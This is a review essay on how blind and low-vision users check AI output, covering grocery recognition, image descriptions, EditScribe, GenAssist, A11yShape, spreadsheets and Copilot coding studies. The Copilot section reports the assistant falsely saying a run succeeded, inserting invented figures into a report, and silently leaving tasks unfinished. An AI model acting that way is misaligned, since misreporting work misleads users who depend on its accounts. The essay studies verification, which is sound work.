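In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) directly measured how well participants detected recognition errors. They delivered 15 grocery items and a phone running an object-recognition app to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. Some items, such as chicken broth and diced tomatoes, were easy to tell apart by feel, while others, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, were not.

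The experimenter first went through the list of items. Participants then picked up an item at random, photographed it and heard the app's answer. If the app said "Don't know", they took another picture. Once it named a product, they said whether they thought the name was right and how certain they were. They did this for all 15 items, then repeated the task in a different order.

The app was right 76% of the time, so each person heard about seven wrong names in 30 trials. On average, participants caught 49% of these errors and rejected fewer than one correct name each.

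On average, participants accepted about 25.5 names each, of which 3.7 were wrong. Their judgement therefore reduced the error rate from roughly 24% of the names they heard to 14% of the names they accepted. When they objected to a name, they were right about four times out of five. An objection was much stronger evidence that a name was wrong than acceptance was that a name was right.

Participants were almost as confident when they accepted a wrong name (certain or very certain in 84% of those trials) as when they accepted a correct one (90%).

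Participants did not get better at catching errors with practice. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant, while their average decision time fell from 6.75 to 4.22 seconds. They also became less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same item a different name the second time. Hong and Kacorri mention no feedback between the rounds, so participants probably had little chance to learn which judgements were wrong.

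The test was easier than daily life in that participants knew they were looking for errors and had heard the full list of possible answers. But they had only one app, and several of the products were nearly identical, which made it harder. The app's accuracy is outdated because it used InceptionV3, an image classifier much older than today's models, and could only name an object, not describe it. The detection rate may be less outdated, since some products, such as cans of Diet Coke and Coca-Cola, still feel the same.

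### Captions, touch and several descriptions at once

In 2017 MacLeod and colleagues studied groups of six and 100 blind people. According to Hong and Kacorri, this work showed that blind users tended to overtrust automatic captions on social media images, even when the captions were wrong and made no sense. That captioning software is now obsolete, but newer descriptions may be harder to doubt because they are more fluent.

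MacLeod and colleagues proposed telling users how confident the system was. Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether this would help. One interviewee's app had identified their cat as a rattlesnake, and they would have liked to hear that it was only 10% sure. Another objected that an app reading a document has no original to compare its reading with, so its confidence rating can only be based on its own measurements.

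*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) summarises a 2022 study of ImageExplorer, a system that lets people explore an image by touch in several layers of detail instead of hearing a single caption. Blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors. Greater scepticism does not necessarily mean better detection, because a person who doubts everything will also doubt correct descriptions.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether people find more errors when they can compare several descriptions. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe nine difficult images three times, which gave nine descriptions per image. Fifteen blind and low-vision participants then had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable. For each image, they got either one description,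 a list of all nine, or a single text that merged the nine and summarised where the models agreed and disagreed.

| What participants received | Claims flagged per image | Correct claims flagged as wrong or speculative | Perceived reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5 of 23 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine | 2.24 | 17 of 86 | 4.76 |
| Merged text and summary | 2.62 | 13 of 104 | 3.93 |

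The third column leaves out remarks on matters of opinion and a few irrelevant comments. False alarms rose in number but not as a share of what people flagged, so participants weren't simply objecting to everything.

Chen and colleagues report that their merged version let people identify 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as a single description did. This probably overstates the benefit, because the merged text kept every distinct claim from nine descriptions and so contained more errors to find. They do not say what share of the available errors people caught, so their result can't be compared with Hong and Kacorri's 49%.

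The experiment does show clearly which clues people used. With a single description, they mostly objected to missing detail or hesitant wording. One participant judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among those with the most factual errors. With several descriptions, inconsistency accounted for about 95% of the claims they flagged. Relying on inconsistency can cause false alarms, and one participant doubted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. It also fails when all the models make the same mistake, and one participant said she felt "pretty secure" about anything the models agreed on. Chen and colleagues had chosen images likely to make the models differ, so their study provides little evidence about shared mistakes.

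All three models are now well out of date. Newer ones may disagree less often, which would give users fewer warnings, but they may also make fewer errors.

### Why sceptical users still miss errors

Tang and colleagues say their interviewees approached all information, from humans as well as AI, with "everyday uncertainty", expecting mistakes and taking what was useful from imperfect answers. One man used AI to get an outline of an article but always read the article afterwards. This caution is hard to reconcile with the results for Hong and Kacorri's participants, who missed half the errors and usually felt certain when they did.

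Part of the explanation is that people who doubt an app in general still don't know which of its answers to doubt. A person may know that an app is often wrong and still have no reason to question "Diet Coke" when holding a can of the right size and weight. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7 before the experiment, but gave the individual descriptions in the test an average of 5.78, even though the images were deliberately difficult. The two questions differed somewhat, so the comparison is only suggestive.

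People also learn mainly from the mistakes they discover. Hong and Kacorri interviewed their participants about the apps they used in daily life, covering 20 person-app pairs. In nine of these, the person never verified the results, and in six, the person reported never encountering a misrecognition. Someone who seldom checks will find few errors and may reasonably conclude that there are few. After the test, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors had been hard to identify.

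When people do notice a bad answer, they often blame themselves. All of Adnin and Das's interviewees first suspected the photo when an image description was wrong. Be My AI described the man in the picture with his dog as holding the cane and the leash in the wrong hands, and one woman wondered whether the image had been reversed during uploading, but it had not. Sakib and colleagues found the same habit and call it "self-blame bias". The suspicion is sensible because bad photos do cause errors, but it leads people to retake the photo and ask the same model again when they might do better to ask somebody else.

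The interviews and the test also measured different things. Interviewees described everything they might do over several days, including calling a relative, while Hong and Kacorri's participants judged each answer within seconds. People who catch half the errors on first hearing may eventually catch most of the important ones, but none of these studies shows whether they do.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Hong and Kacorri's study had only 12 participants, who varied widely, so a rough 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 30% to 70%. Four of the 12 were legally blind but had some remaining vision, and at least one used it to judge the app's answers. The interview studies mostly recruited experienced AI users, often through blindness organisations, who may check more skilfully than others. Sakib and colleagues' study shares two authors and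 a main recruitment channel with Dey and colleagues' study, so some people may have been interviewed for both.

People can also describe a method in an interview without using it often or well. Observed sessions, such as the spreadsheet study discussed later, come closer to showing what they do. The interviews establish that blind users check AI output in a variety of ways, but they do not show how many errors a second app catches that another photo would miss, or how often a sighted helper finds errors that both missed. Someone overseeing AI would need this information to decide which methods to copy.

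## Blind users editing images and 3D models through descriptions

The people in the interview studies mostly wanted to know what something was. Someone who asks an AI to edit a photograph also has to find out whether it made the requested change and whether it changed anything else. Researchers have observed blind people checking edits to images and 3D models using prototypes that describe the results in words.

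### How EditScribe describes an edit

*EditScribe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a prototype that lets blind people edit photographs by typing requests. Before any editing, software outlines and numbers the objects in the picture. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could interpret images, then writes a general description of the picture and a list of the objects. The numbers let the user refer to "object 7" if the names are confusing.

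Suppose the user types "remove the orange cat." GPT-4 classifies this as an edit rather than a question and identifies the action and the object. A separate image tool then makes the edit. EditScribe has tools for blurring an object, removing it, changing its colour or brightness, and adding text. GPT-4V then writes four kinds of feedback, each based on different input.

| Feedback | What it covers | What GPT-4V works from |
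|---|---|---|
| Change summary | The main differences between the two versions | The images before and after the edit |
| AI judgement | Whether the edit succeeded, with reasons | Both images, the request, and the old and new descriptions |
| New general description | The picture as it now stands | The edited image only |
| New object descriptions | Each object in detail | The edited image, with its objects outlined and numbered |

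The different inputs give the user a chance to notice contradictions. A model given the request to remove the cat may be biased towards reporting that it is gone. GPT-4V writes the new general description without the request or the earlier picture, so if that description still mentions an orange cat, the user has good reason to doubt the edit. The change summary is also written without the request, which makes it a better place to look for unrequested changes. The AI judgement is the least independent of the four because it draws on the other descriptions. It can repeat their mistakes, in which case its agreement with them means little.

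EditScribe avoids the most obvious form of self-grading because the tools that edit the image do not write the feedback. But if GPT-4V misreads part of the image, the same error may appear in all four pieces of feedback. An edit can also go wrong before any image tool runs if the system misunderstands the request. For example, one man repeatedly asked for a blue bow tie on a cat, and EditScribe recoloured the cat.

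### How confident the participants were

Ten people tried EditScribe in Zoom sessions of about two hours. Eight were totally blind, one had some light perception and one had low vision. After a tutorial, they made one edit of each kind, working on each until they were satisfied that it was done. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I am confident that the edit is successful."

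| Edit | Average confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Add text to the image | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Change the colour of a wall | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Remove a bowl | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Blur a person | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Brighten a dog | 5.3 | 1.1 |

Participants were surest about text and colour, where the different kinds of feedback generally agreed. Low scores had several causes. One man gave the blurring a 2 because he had expected the whole body to be blurred and the feedback mentioned only the face. His doubt was specific and may well have been justified. Others did not know what result to expect. One wasn't sure what was supposed to happen when he made something brighter, and another had the same trouble with blurring. They lacked some expertise as well as sight, so they had no clear idea of a successful edit to compare the description with.

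The tone of the feedback also affected participants' confidence. One participant gave EditScribe some credit only because it sounded confident that the edit had succeeded. Another read that an edit "appears to be successful" and asked whether it was. The same model produced the wording in both cases, and Chang and colleagues did not test whether its confident statements were more often correct.

The researchers measured participants' confidence but not the share of errors they caught. All ten participants completed all five basic edits, but a task counted as complete when the participant confirmed it. The researchers did not plant any failed edits or report how often participants accepted a bad result. The score of 6.4 therefore shows how sure participants felt. Hong and Kacorri's grocery test gives some reason for caution, since its participants were almost as confident about the wrong names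 they accepted as about the right ones.

Most participants wanted a sighted person to look at an image before they posted it. One said he trusted the system to some extent, "But it's not 100%." This preference depended on the stakes. When participants edited a photo for a lost-cat notice, one woman said she would post it unchecked if it was urgent and nobody was available, because she knew it showed her cat and her phone number. Participants also suggested checks they could do without a sighted helper, such as running text-recognition software over words they had added. One man would send the picture to his embosser, which prints raised images, and feel whether simple shapes were in the right places.

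Not everybody wanted more checking. A data analyst who used AI every day thought four kinds of feedback were too many, and that most people would be happy with a short description of the change and a statement that it had worked. That would be quicker to hear but would remove most opportunities to notice a contradiction.

### Contradictions as a warning

When the accounts of an edit disagreed, participants often asked a follow-up question. The same data analyst routinely compared the change summary with the AI judgement. According to the summary of one edit, a person had been removed, but according to the judgement, the woman could no longer be clearly identified. The analyst asked whether there was a blurred human figure in the background, was told "yes," and concluded that the summary was wrong.

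She was probably right, because the exercise with the cat called for blurring the woman, and EditScribe's blurring tool does not remove anything. But her check was weaker than it looks, because the question was leading and the answer came from the same model that had generated both conflicting accounts.

Other contradictions were harder to interpret. A man changed a cat's bow tie from red to blue. The original description mentioned a bell on the tie, but after one attempt the bell had become "a button or ornament," and after another the tie had polka dots. He could not tell whether the edit had added the dots or earlier descriptions had left them out. The recolouring tool only shifts an object's hue, so the description was probably at fault, but a user would need to know how the tool works to conclude that.

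Similar confusion arose when participants brightened the white dog. The object descriptions then sometimes called it cream or light-coloured, and one man wondered whether cream was brighter than white. EditScribe brightens an object by adding the same amount to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which moves any colour towards white, so the dog had probably not turned cream and only the wording had changed.

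Some invented details are implausible enough for a listener to recognize as errors. When one participant brightened a towel in a bathroom, EditScribe reported that something resembling a penguin had appeared. Polka dots on a bow tie are harder to dismiss because they are plausible. GPT-4V is now several generations out of date, so current models probably invent details less often, but the remaining errors may be more plausible and therefore harder to notice.

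A contradiction is more informative when the accounts come from different models, as they did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier. But even one model can contradict itself when a question is worded slightly differently. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, and it answered that they didn't really. When asked whether the clothes went well with each other, it described them as "a fairly standard casual combination." Users can check important details by asking about them in more than one way, but some of the conflicts they find will come from the wording and not from an error.

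### Questions with known answers

One EditScribe user was not sure the system had removed a bowl from a picture. He asked whether there was a bowl in the picture, and EditScribe said no. He then asked whether there was a dog and whether there was a man, already knowing that there was a dog and no man. EditScribe got both right, and he concluded that the bowl was gone. He had rated his confidence in the removal at 4, and said afterwards that he could have rated it higher.

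The questions were sensible because a system that denied everything would have failed on the dog, and one that agreed with everything would have failed on the man. But both were probably easier than the question of whether the bowl was gone. A dog is a prominent object, while a badly removed bowl may leave only a smudge or part of a rim. A describer can correctly answer every question whose answer the user already knows and still be wrong about the edit.

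This man was totally blind and the researchers had supplied the picture, so he must have learned the answers to his questions beforehand, either from the researchers' instructions or from EditScribe's earlier descriptions. If he relied on the descriptions, his questions tested whether the system was consistent, not whether it was correct.

Questions that users already know the answer to are more useful when they learned the answer from something other than the tool. Five participants brought their own photographs and knew what was in them. One knew that he was wearing a watch and a T-shirt with writing on it, but EditScribe did not identify the watch or the writing as editable. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said that if one model described a medicine bottle as square and another described it as round, he could hold the bottle to find out, and would then be warier of the model that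 was wrong. This fits Dey and colleagues' finding that checking was easiest when people already knew something about the content.

Participants also asked different questions about the point they were unsure of. After removing the bowl, one asked how many bowls were in the picture, and another asked whether there was any ceramic material. The second question is especially good because it could reveal a leftover fragment that the system would no longer call a bowl. One participant asked whether the image looked doctored, which would be more useful if the describer were good at spotting signs of editing.

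### Questions taken from the request

Users have to think of good questions before they can ask them. *GenAssist* (Huh, Peng and Pavel, 2023) presents a system that writes many of the questions automatically. It helps blind people choose among the four candidate pictures that Midjourney, an image generator, produces for each request.

Suppose a blogger enters the prompt "a young chef is cooking dinner for his parents." GPT-4 uses only this prompt to generate questions: is there a chef, how old is he, is he cooking, and are his parents present? A different model, BLIP-2, answers them for each picture. In the paper's example, three of the four pictures show a child and one shows a young man, and one of the four has no parents in it. GPT-4 then summarises the answers without access to the pictures. GenAssist also includes a fixed set of questions about details the prompt may not mention, such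 as colours, lighting and visible errors, and uses two further models to answer some of them.

The model that made the pictures therefore does not check them, and GPT-4 chooses the questions from the request before anyone knows how the pictures turned out. Without set questions, a describer could leave out the parents.

Huh and colleagues checked the answers for 80 pictures. GenAssist was right on 92.8% of the questions taken from requests, but on only 82.9% of the objects it listed and 71.8% of its answers about perspective. It reported visible errors in only five pictures and was right about three. It missed others, because a human describer noted faults in the fingers or clothing in all four pictures of one set.

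Twelve blind and low-vision people who regularly made or used images then compared GenAssist with a simpler interface that offered a short caption, a list of objects and a way to ask BLIP-2 questions. They rated GenAssist much more useful for telling the pictures apart (an average of 1.50 against 3.58 when judging ready-made pictures, on a scale where 1 is best). When making their own pictures, five of them revised their requests with GenAssist, and none did with the simpler interface. One woman asked for a busy cook whose food was "smoking." She learned from the descriptions that several pictures showed the cook smoking instead, so she changed the word to "smoldered."

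When judging ready-made pictures, all 12 participants asked follow-up questions with the simpler interface, but only one did with GenAssist. GenAssist saved them effort and often asked questions they would not have thought of, but it also led them to probe less on their own.

Participants' own questions could mislead them. The simpler interface listed a lollipop in a picture that had none. A participant asked where the lollipop was, and BLIP-2 replied that it was in the man's mouth. Asking whether there was a lollipop would have been safer, because a "where" question presupposes that there is one.

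Three participants using GenAssist noticed conflicting information. For one picture, the summary described a woman walking down a street, but BLIP-2 answered "yes" when asked whether she was dancing. One participant reasoned that a single frame might not capture the movement and decided that she was dancing. Participants did not notice the errors when nothing conflicted. The woman making the cooking picture wanted her cook to look stressed, and she rejected one image because GenAssist described the cook as happy, although the cook's expression was actually neutral. Such a mistake is especially hard to discover because the user has no reason to return to a picture she has rejected.

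### Reading the code behind a shape

A blind user editing an image has to rely on a description of the result. With some 3D models, the user can instead read the code that programs such as OpenSCAD use to build the shape. A screen reader can read this code exactly, and the code determines the shape rather than just describing it.

*A11yShape* (Zhang, Faruqi and colleagues, 2025) connects a 3D model's code to three other views of the model: a hierarchical list of its parts, a description written by GPT-4o, and the picture on the screen. When the user selects a propeller in the list, the system highlights the code that produces the propeller, describes it and marks it in the picture. GPT-4o works from the code and images of the model from six sides. Change lists record edits exactly, such as a cylinder's height going from 5 to 10. Gene Kim, a blind co-author, tested early versions, and the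 team later listed the user's changes separately from the AI's.

Four blind and low-vision programmers, none of whom had made 3D models before, used the system in three sessions of two and a half hours each. They produced 12 models. One man began by asking for an entire helicopter in a single request. The result had a cylindrical body instead of the elliptical one he wanted, and he could find only one of the two landing gears. He started again and built it part by part, checking each addition before making the next. This made the checks much easier because each description covered only a small change.

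Later, the system described two landing gears, but with his limited vision he could make out only one. More descriptions might not have resolved this contradiction. He read the highlighted code and found that both gears existed but were not properly attached to the body, then corrected their position.

Even so, the finished helicopter's main rotor floated above the body, its tail rotor stuck out too far and its landing gear cut into the body. Participants typically treated a model as finished once it broadly matched what they had in mind. The code did contain evidence of the faults. From the figures that Zhang and colleagues give, the body appears to reach 25 units above its centre, while the rotor's hub starts at 30, leaving a gap of five units. The subtraction is simple, but the user first has to suspect a gap, find both numbers and know how the software scales and moves each part. Participants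 described this kind of spatial calculation as one of their main difficulties.

Software could do the arithmetic for blind users. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not automatically detect misaligned or colliding parts, and they propose adding this feature. Such a check would be more independent than another description from GPT-4o because it would calculate the distances directly from the geometry.

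Before the main sessions, 15 sighted people with 3D modelling experience rated eight of the AI's descriptions alongside images of the models. Average scores ranged from 4.11 out of 5 for completeness to 4.52 for avoiding invented details. Yet the AI gave one of the blind programmers different counts of the same objects in one model, and he lost some of his trust in the system. Another handed all the modelling to the AI, which was fast but left him less familiar with the result and less able to step in when the AI reached its limits.

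### What an accurate description leaves out

Kim then led *Beyond Being Accurate*, a study of whether error-free descriptions would be good enough for editing. First, 12 sighted people described 3D models to him while he reproduced them in clay. The team turned their ways of describing into scripts and checked the scripts for accuracy. Sighted researchers then played an AI assistant, reading from the scripts to ten blind and low-vision participants, who asked questions, made a clay copy and then proposed a change to the model.

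Participants usually got a general impression of the object, but many discovered what they did not know only when they had to specify a change. One decided to add claws to a dragon without knowing whether it already had them. Another wanted to know about any writing on a model of the US Supreme Court, but the description had not mentioned any. The study calls this the "use-to-editing gap." A rough idea of how an object looks is enough to choose it, but editing it requires knowing about every feature the change might affect.

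Inaccuracy is therefore only one of four ways the study found that a description can fail. A description can also be incomplete. It can state a correct fact in a way the listener cannot picture, as when an AI description in the A11yShape study compared a virus to a spider and the listener had never touched a spider. Or the listener can miss available information because she does not know what to ask for. A sighted reviewer comparing the text with the model is unlikely to notice either of the last two failures.

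Every participant found the opening overview overwhelming, yet nearly all wanted details that the scripts lacked, so adding detail alone does not solve the problem. One participant estimated that it might take three pages of description to convey what a sighted person gets in 15 seconds.

Five participants tested their understanding by asking the assistant to confirm a guess, such as whether an animal's tail was attached to its back. The study recommends that systems offer several descriptions of the same feature so that users can check them against one another. This should help users notice their own misunderstandings. It probably helps less with the describer's mistakes, which the study could not test because its scripts contained no errors.

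The clay copies also allow a rough comparison between confidence and understanding. Two participants rated their confidence at 7 out of 7 for both of their models, but a sighted researcher gave all four of their copies the lowest score in the study, both for the individual parts and for how they fitted together. Another participant rated her confidence at 2 and scored 6 for the overall structure. This is weak evidence, because only one person scored the copies and some participants may have been bad at sculpting. The study draws no conclusions from the confidence ratings.

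A printed copy of the model would let people check its shape by touch. One of the A11yShape programmers thought that no description, however detailed, could replace this. Printing after every change would be slow and expensive, so Zhang and colleagues suggest working from descriptions and code, then printing the model as a final check.

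## Blind users checking AI changes to spreadsheets and code

The programmers in the A11yShape study could read the exact code when a description left them in doubt. In a spreadsheet, a screen reader can speak the exact figure or formula in a cell, but a blind user usually depends on someone's description to learn how a chart looks. Most programs are entirely text, and a programmer can also run them to find out what they do.

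### The spreadsheet study

In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind people, 11 totally blind and one legally blind, using AI assistants for spreadsheet tasks that required accuracy. Participants shared their screens over Zoom for about two hours, using their own screen readers and the AI tool they preferred, most often ChatGPT.

Each participant worked on one of two files. The first contained World Bank inflation figures for 162 countries from 2013 to 2023, and the tasks were to extract information, analyse trends and create a chart. A complete table of that size has nearly 1,800 figures, which a screen reader user moves through cell by cell. The second was a marksheet for 100 students, and the tasks were to add formulas, improve the layout and apply conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their contents (failing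 marks in red, for example).

Every participant checked the AI's work, and all of them said they never fully trusted it. Perera and colleagues identified five checking strategies.

| Strategy | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Manual checks | Sorted data, searched for values, filtered cells by colour and inspected individual cells |
| Asking the same AI | Asked follow-up questions, requested its code or reasoning, or started a fresh chat |
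| Asking another AI | Gave the output to a different model or an image description app (9 of 12 participants) |
| Asking a sighted person | Said they would seek this help for visual tasks (all but one participant) |
| Using prior knowledge | Compared the output with what they already knew about the data |

Manual checks come closest to direct inspection. If an AI names the country with the highest inflation in 2022, the user can sort the 2022 inflation column and hear which country comes first. Excel does the sorting, so the result doesn't depend on the language model. Manual checks can also cover some visual features, because a spreadsheet stores a cell's colour as data. For example, a user can filter a column of students' marks to show only the red cells, then listen to the marks to check whether those students failed.

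The researchers observed 18 errors, 15 of them in visual tasks. Some charts were missing, were cut off, misrepresented the data or had a duplicated legend. Conditional formatting was sometimes absent or in the wrong colour. Participants missed roughly half of the visual errors. The other three errors are too few to show how reliably people catch mistakes in numbers.

The spreadsheet users had much more time and a choice of tools, but they detected visual errors at a rate close to the 49% in Hong and Kacorri's grocery test. Many of their extra checks produced only another description. For instance, the image description apps worked from screenshots, so they could not detect errors off the screen.

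Participants also sometimes gained false confidence when separate chats or different models agreed on a wrong answer. Starting a fresh chat can stop a model from sticking to its earlier answer, but the second answer still comes from the same model. The next section explains how much shared mistakes weaken a second opinion.

Accessible interfaces and well-known brands also made participants more trusting. One participant acknowledged agreeing with an AI even when its data was wrong. An interface that works well with a screen reader makes an answer easier to check, but doesn't show that the answer is right.

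Ten of the 12 participants said that access to the model's reasoning made them more confident. The reasoning might reveal that the model had used the wrong column, but a person can also become more confident without catching more errors. The reasoning was often hard to find because screen readers skipped the controls that opened it and went straight to the answer.

Eleven participants said they would ask sighted colleagues for help with visual tasks, so in ordinary work a colleague might have caught some of the missed errors. The study is therefore better evidence of what blind users notice on their own than of the quality of the work they would hand in.

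### Reading and running code

Besides reading the code itself, programmers have two tools that provide evidence about a change without relying on the AI's account of it.

The first is the diff, a list of the lines that differ between two versions of a file. A version control system such as Git keeps the earlier versions and can produce this list. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to correct how a calculator divides, and the agent also changes how the calculator rounds. The agent's summary may leave out the rounding change, but the diff will include it because Git compares the files themselves. The programmer still has to judge whether each change is right, and a long diff takes a long time to hear.

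The second tool is a test, a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. One test for the calculator might divide six by zero and check for an error message. The outcome appears as text, so a blind programmer can read it as well as anyone else.

A test works like a known-answer question, but the programmer runs it on the program itself instead of asking a describer. If a calculator fails a correct test of division by zero, the programmer knows the calculator is faulty.

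For these reasons, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats software engineering as a field where AI agents' work is unusually easy to inspect, and adds that programmers can often reverse a failed change. But it describes tests as only partial specifications. The calculator could pass the division test and still handle negative numbers wrongly.

Tests give a programmer a more independent check when she chooses the inputs and expected answers herself, even if the AI writes the code that runs them. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, and the tests are instead generated with the code. An AI that has misunderstood the task can then build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

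A blind programmer can therefore access most of the evidence about a program, and the main obstacle is the effort of going through it. Judging how a web page or app looks is an exception, because it still requires sight or a description.

### Two weeks with GitHub Copilot

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, measured some of this effort. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI do most of the programming. Thirteen of the 16 participants were totally blind and three had low vision. Four of the study's five authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot, the product they studied.

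Copilot works inside a code editor. In Ask mode, it answers questions and suggests code. In Edit mode, it applies changes to files. In Agent mode, it plans a task, edits files, runs commands and tries to correct its own errors.

Participants first completed a tutorial, a programming task that took about an hour, and an interview. They then used Copilot in their regular work for two weeks and kept a diary of notable experiences, recording 16 satisfactory and 15 unsatisfactory ones. Fifteen participants returned for a follow-up interview.

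The programming task was to extend one of two parts of a chat application, analyse data for a report, or find the bugs in a calculator. The researchers had made sure that advanced models could not solve any of these tasks in one attempt. Only one of the 16 participants met every requirement. Sighted engineers who tried the tasks with Copilot finished the chat and data tasks in 20 to 30 minutes, but they all had more than five years' professional experience. Some participants had been programming for only a year or two, and most knew little about Copilot's more advanced features.

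Participants spent an average of 11.73 minutes reviewing Copilot's responses, more than on any other activity and almost a third of the time they themselves spent on programming work. They spent the second most time, 7.51 minutes, preparing and writing prompts. In the final version of the study, *Programmers Who Use Screen Readers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2026), manual coding made up only about a quarter of the task time.

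Participants had trouble keeping track of what they had reviewed. One man said the diff mixed unchanged, deleted and added lines, so he had to remember what he had just heard. Another lost count of the changed blocks he still had to check. A third was never sure he had checked everything when Copilot changed several blocks at once. Software could solve some of these problems, for example by announcing that the user is on the third of nine changes.

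Six participants tried to save effort by asking Copilot about its own output. Three asked whether the code met particular requirements, two asked what the code did, and one asked how credible the output was. All six relied on Copilot to assess its own work, but a programmer can compare an explanation of what the code does with what she wanted, which she can't do with a credibility rating.

### A false success message and invented results

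The two most revealing incidents happened during the data task.

In the first incident, Copilot automatically ran some code for a participant. He switched between the editor and the list of Copilot's messages to review the code changes and the explanation. According to the message list, the run had succeeded, but the terminal, where programs print their output, showed an error. He did not check the terminal until the interviewer drew his attention to it.

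His screen reader could have read the error, but he had to know to look for it. He had looked at the code changes and the explanation, but Copilot had produced both, and only the terminal showed what had happened when the code ran. Another participant said that terminal output wasn't clearly announced, so he couldn't always tell whether a command had run. Agent mode also uses the editor's built-in terminal, while most participants preferred a separate one.

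In the second incident, two participants had each printed the results of an analysis in the terminal and wanted Copilot to insert them into the report. Copilot inserted invented data instead. The participants investigated only after a reminder, then spent a long time switching between windows to compare the figures. "How can we verify it? It can lie," one of them said. The other concluded that if he had to check like this, he would rather copy and paste the results himself.

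An invented figure in the right cell of a table sounds just like a real one, so the participants could not have caught the problem by listening to the report alone. They had to compare it with the terminal output. Ordinary software can do this comparison, and Chen, Qiu and colleagues recommend that assistants automatically check whether text they insert matches its source. Having the analysis program write its results directly into the report would be safer still, because the language model would no longer copy them.

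Omissions were also a problem. One man asked Copilot to complete an entire report and did not realise it had done only the first part until someone told him. Another said Copilot sometimes skipped difficult parts until he prompted it again. He wanted it to state what it had and had not finished.

These incidents involved 2025 models and do not show how often such failures occur. A later section covers how often today's agents give false accounts of their work.

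### Modes that ask before changing files

Participants used Agent mode more than any other mode during the first session. In the follow-up interviews, 12 of the 15 said they often used Ask mode, 10 said Agent mode and five said Edit mode. The size of this shift toward Ask mode is uncertain because use was observed in the first session but self-reported in the interviews.

Most of them considered Ask mode safer because it required their explicit confirmation before Copilot modified a file. One man discussed his plan in Ask mode before letting Copilot change his files. Another let Agent mode write code but ran it himself in his usual terminal. Running the code this way would probably have prevented the first incident, because the user would have heard the error directly.

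Two participants liked a feature that let them select a few lines and ask for a small change, then opened the diff automatically. They made checking easier by limiting how much could change at once, as did the man who rebuilt his helicopter part by part.

In the final version of the study, participants also rated themselves as more resistant to over-relying on Copilot after the two weeks, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.02). These self-ratings don't show that they caught more errors. The participants were mostly men based in China, and programmers elsewhere may work differently.

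### What software professionals do at work

Programmers can damage their reputations by making mistakes in paid work or by asking for too much help. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2026), Cha, Jackson and colleagues interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. They describe a "verification catch-22" in which many participants used AI partly to avoid asking sighted colleagues for help, but when they could not check its output, they had to ask a colleague anyway or risk using incorrect output.

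Asking for help with checking can reveal that a user is blind, which can lose them work. One freelancer had repeatedly lost projects after telling clients that he was visually impaired. Another participant had clients who did not know about their blindness, and preferred not to tell them. People in this position may accept an unchecked answer even when a reliable checker is available.

The interviews also suggest that the safest tasks to give an AI are those whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One programmer said that finding a fault in 1,000 lines of code could take a whole day because it meant reading character by character. ChatGPT found missing parentheses on line 998, and the program worked once the programmer added them. The programmer could check this answer easily because it pointed to a single line and could be tested by running the program.

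Log files, the records a program writes as it runs, are riskier. One man used AI to analyse them because they contained so much irrelevant material, but he worried that his sighted colleagues would not use AI for this and that an error he missed would make him look stupid. If AI analysis finds nothing unusual in a log, the user cannot confirm this by looking at one line and may have to search the whole log, which is the work he wanted to avoid. Searching for words such as "error" or "failed" would at least catch the faults the program had clearly labelled.

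Some participants therefore used AI only for low-stakes tasks, such as standard code and brainstorming. One complained that understanding and fixing the AI's changes could take much longer than writing the code himself.

### Which checks caught errors

None of these studies counted how many errors each method caught, so any comparison has to rest on particular incidents.

Running code can reveal faults that stop it or produce obviously wrong output, but it can miss an incorrect assumption. One woman in the Copilot study described the model making an unstated choice, such as whether to import data by row or by column. The code ran, and she found the error only when she reviewed the code carefully. Testing it on a tiny table whose correct result she already knew might have exposed the error sooner.

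A diff is useful for finding unrequested changes. One man in the study used Git's diff because he found it hard to tell what his AI tool had altered, though he did not find the diff very intuitive. Another participant, who used a less accessible tool, often accepted its suggestions automatically, then read the files and tested the code. He said this made it harder to notice what had changed. Testing can show that the requested feature works but miss an unrelated change.

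People who cannot read code can still test a program by using it. In his American Foundation for the Blind article *DIY Accessibility*, Aaron Preece describes having OpenAI's coding agent Codex make a video game accessible. Preece uses a screen reader and has essentially no coding experience. He plays the game, notes what goes wrong and sends Codex a detailed report, and he has repeated this more than ten times. When a new feature slowed the game down, he noticed the lag and Codex fixed the cause.

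Preece also had Codex build a tool that lists the text and interface elements on each screen of the game, so he can specify which items the screen reader should announce instead of relying on Codex to guess. But he acknowledges that he might not recognise security or privacy problems in the code. Playing the game longer would not necessarily reveal them, because a game can play perfectly while exposing its user's data.

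Using a program is also a weaker check when its output describes something the user cannot see. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance*, Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues (2026) worked for two months with blind and low-vision people who used a coding agent to build their own camera tools. The participants made 37, including one for finding an Uber ride. A user of that tool can hear that it has found the car, but she still has to find out whether it is the right one.

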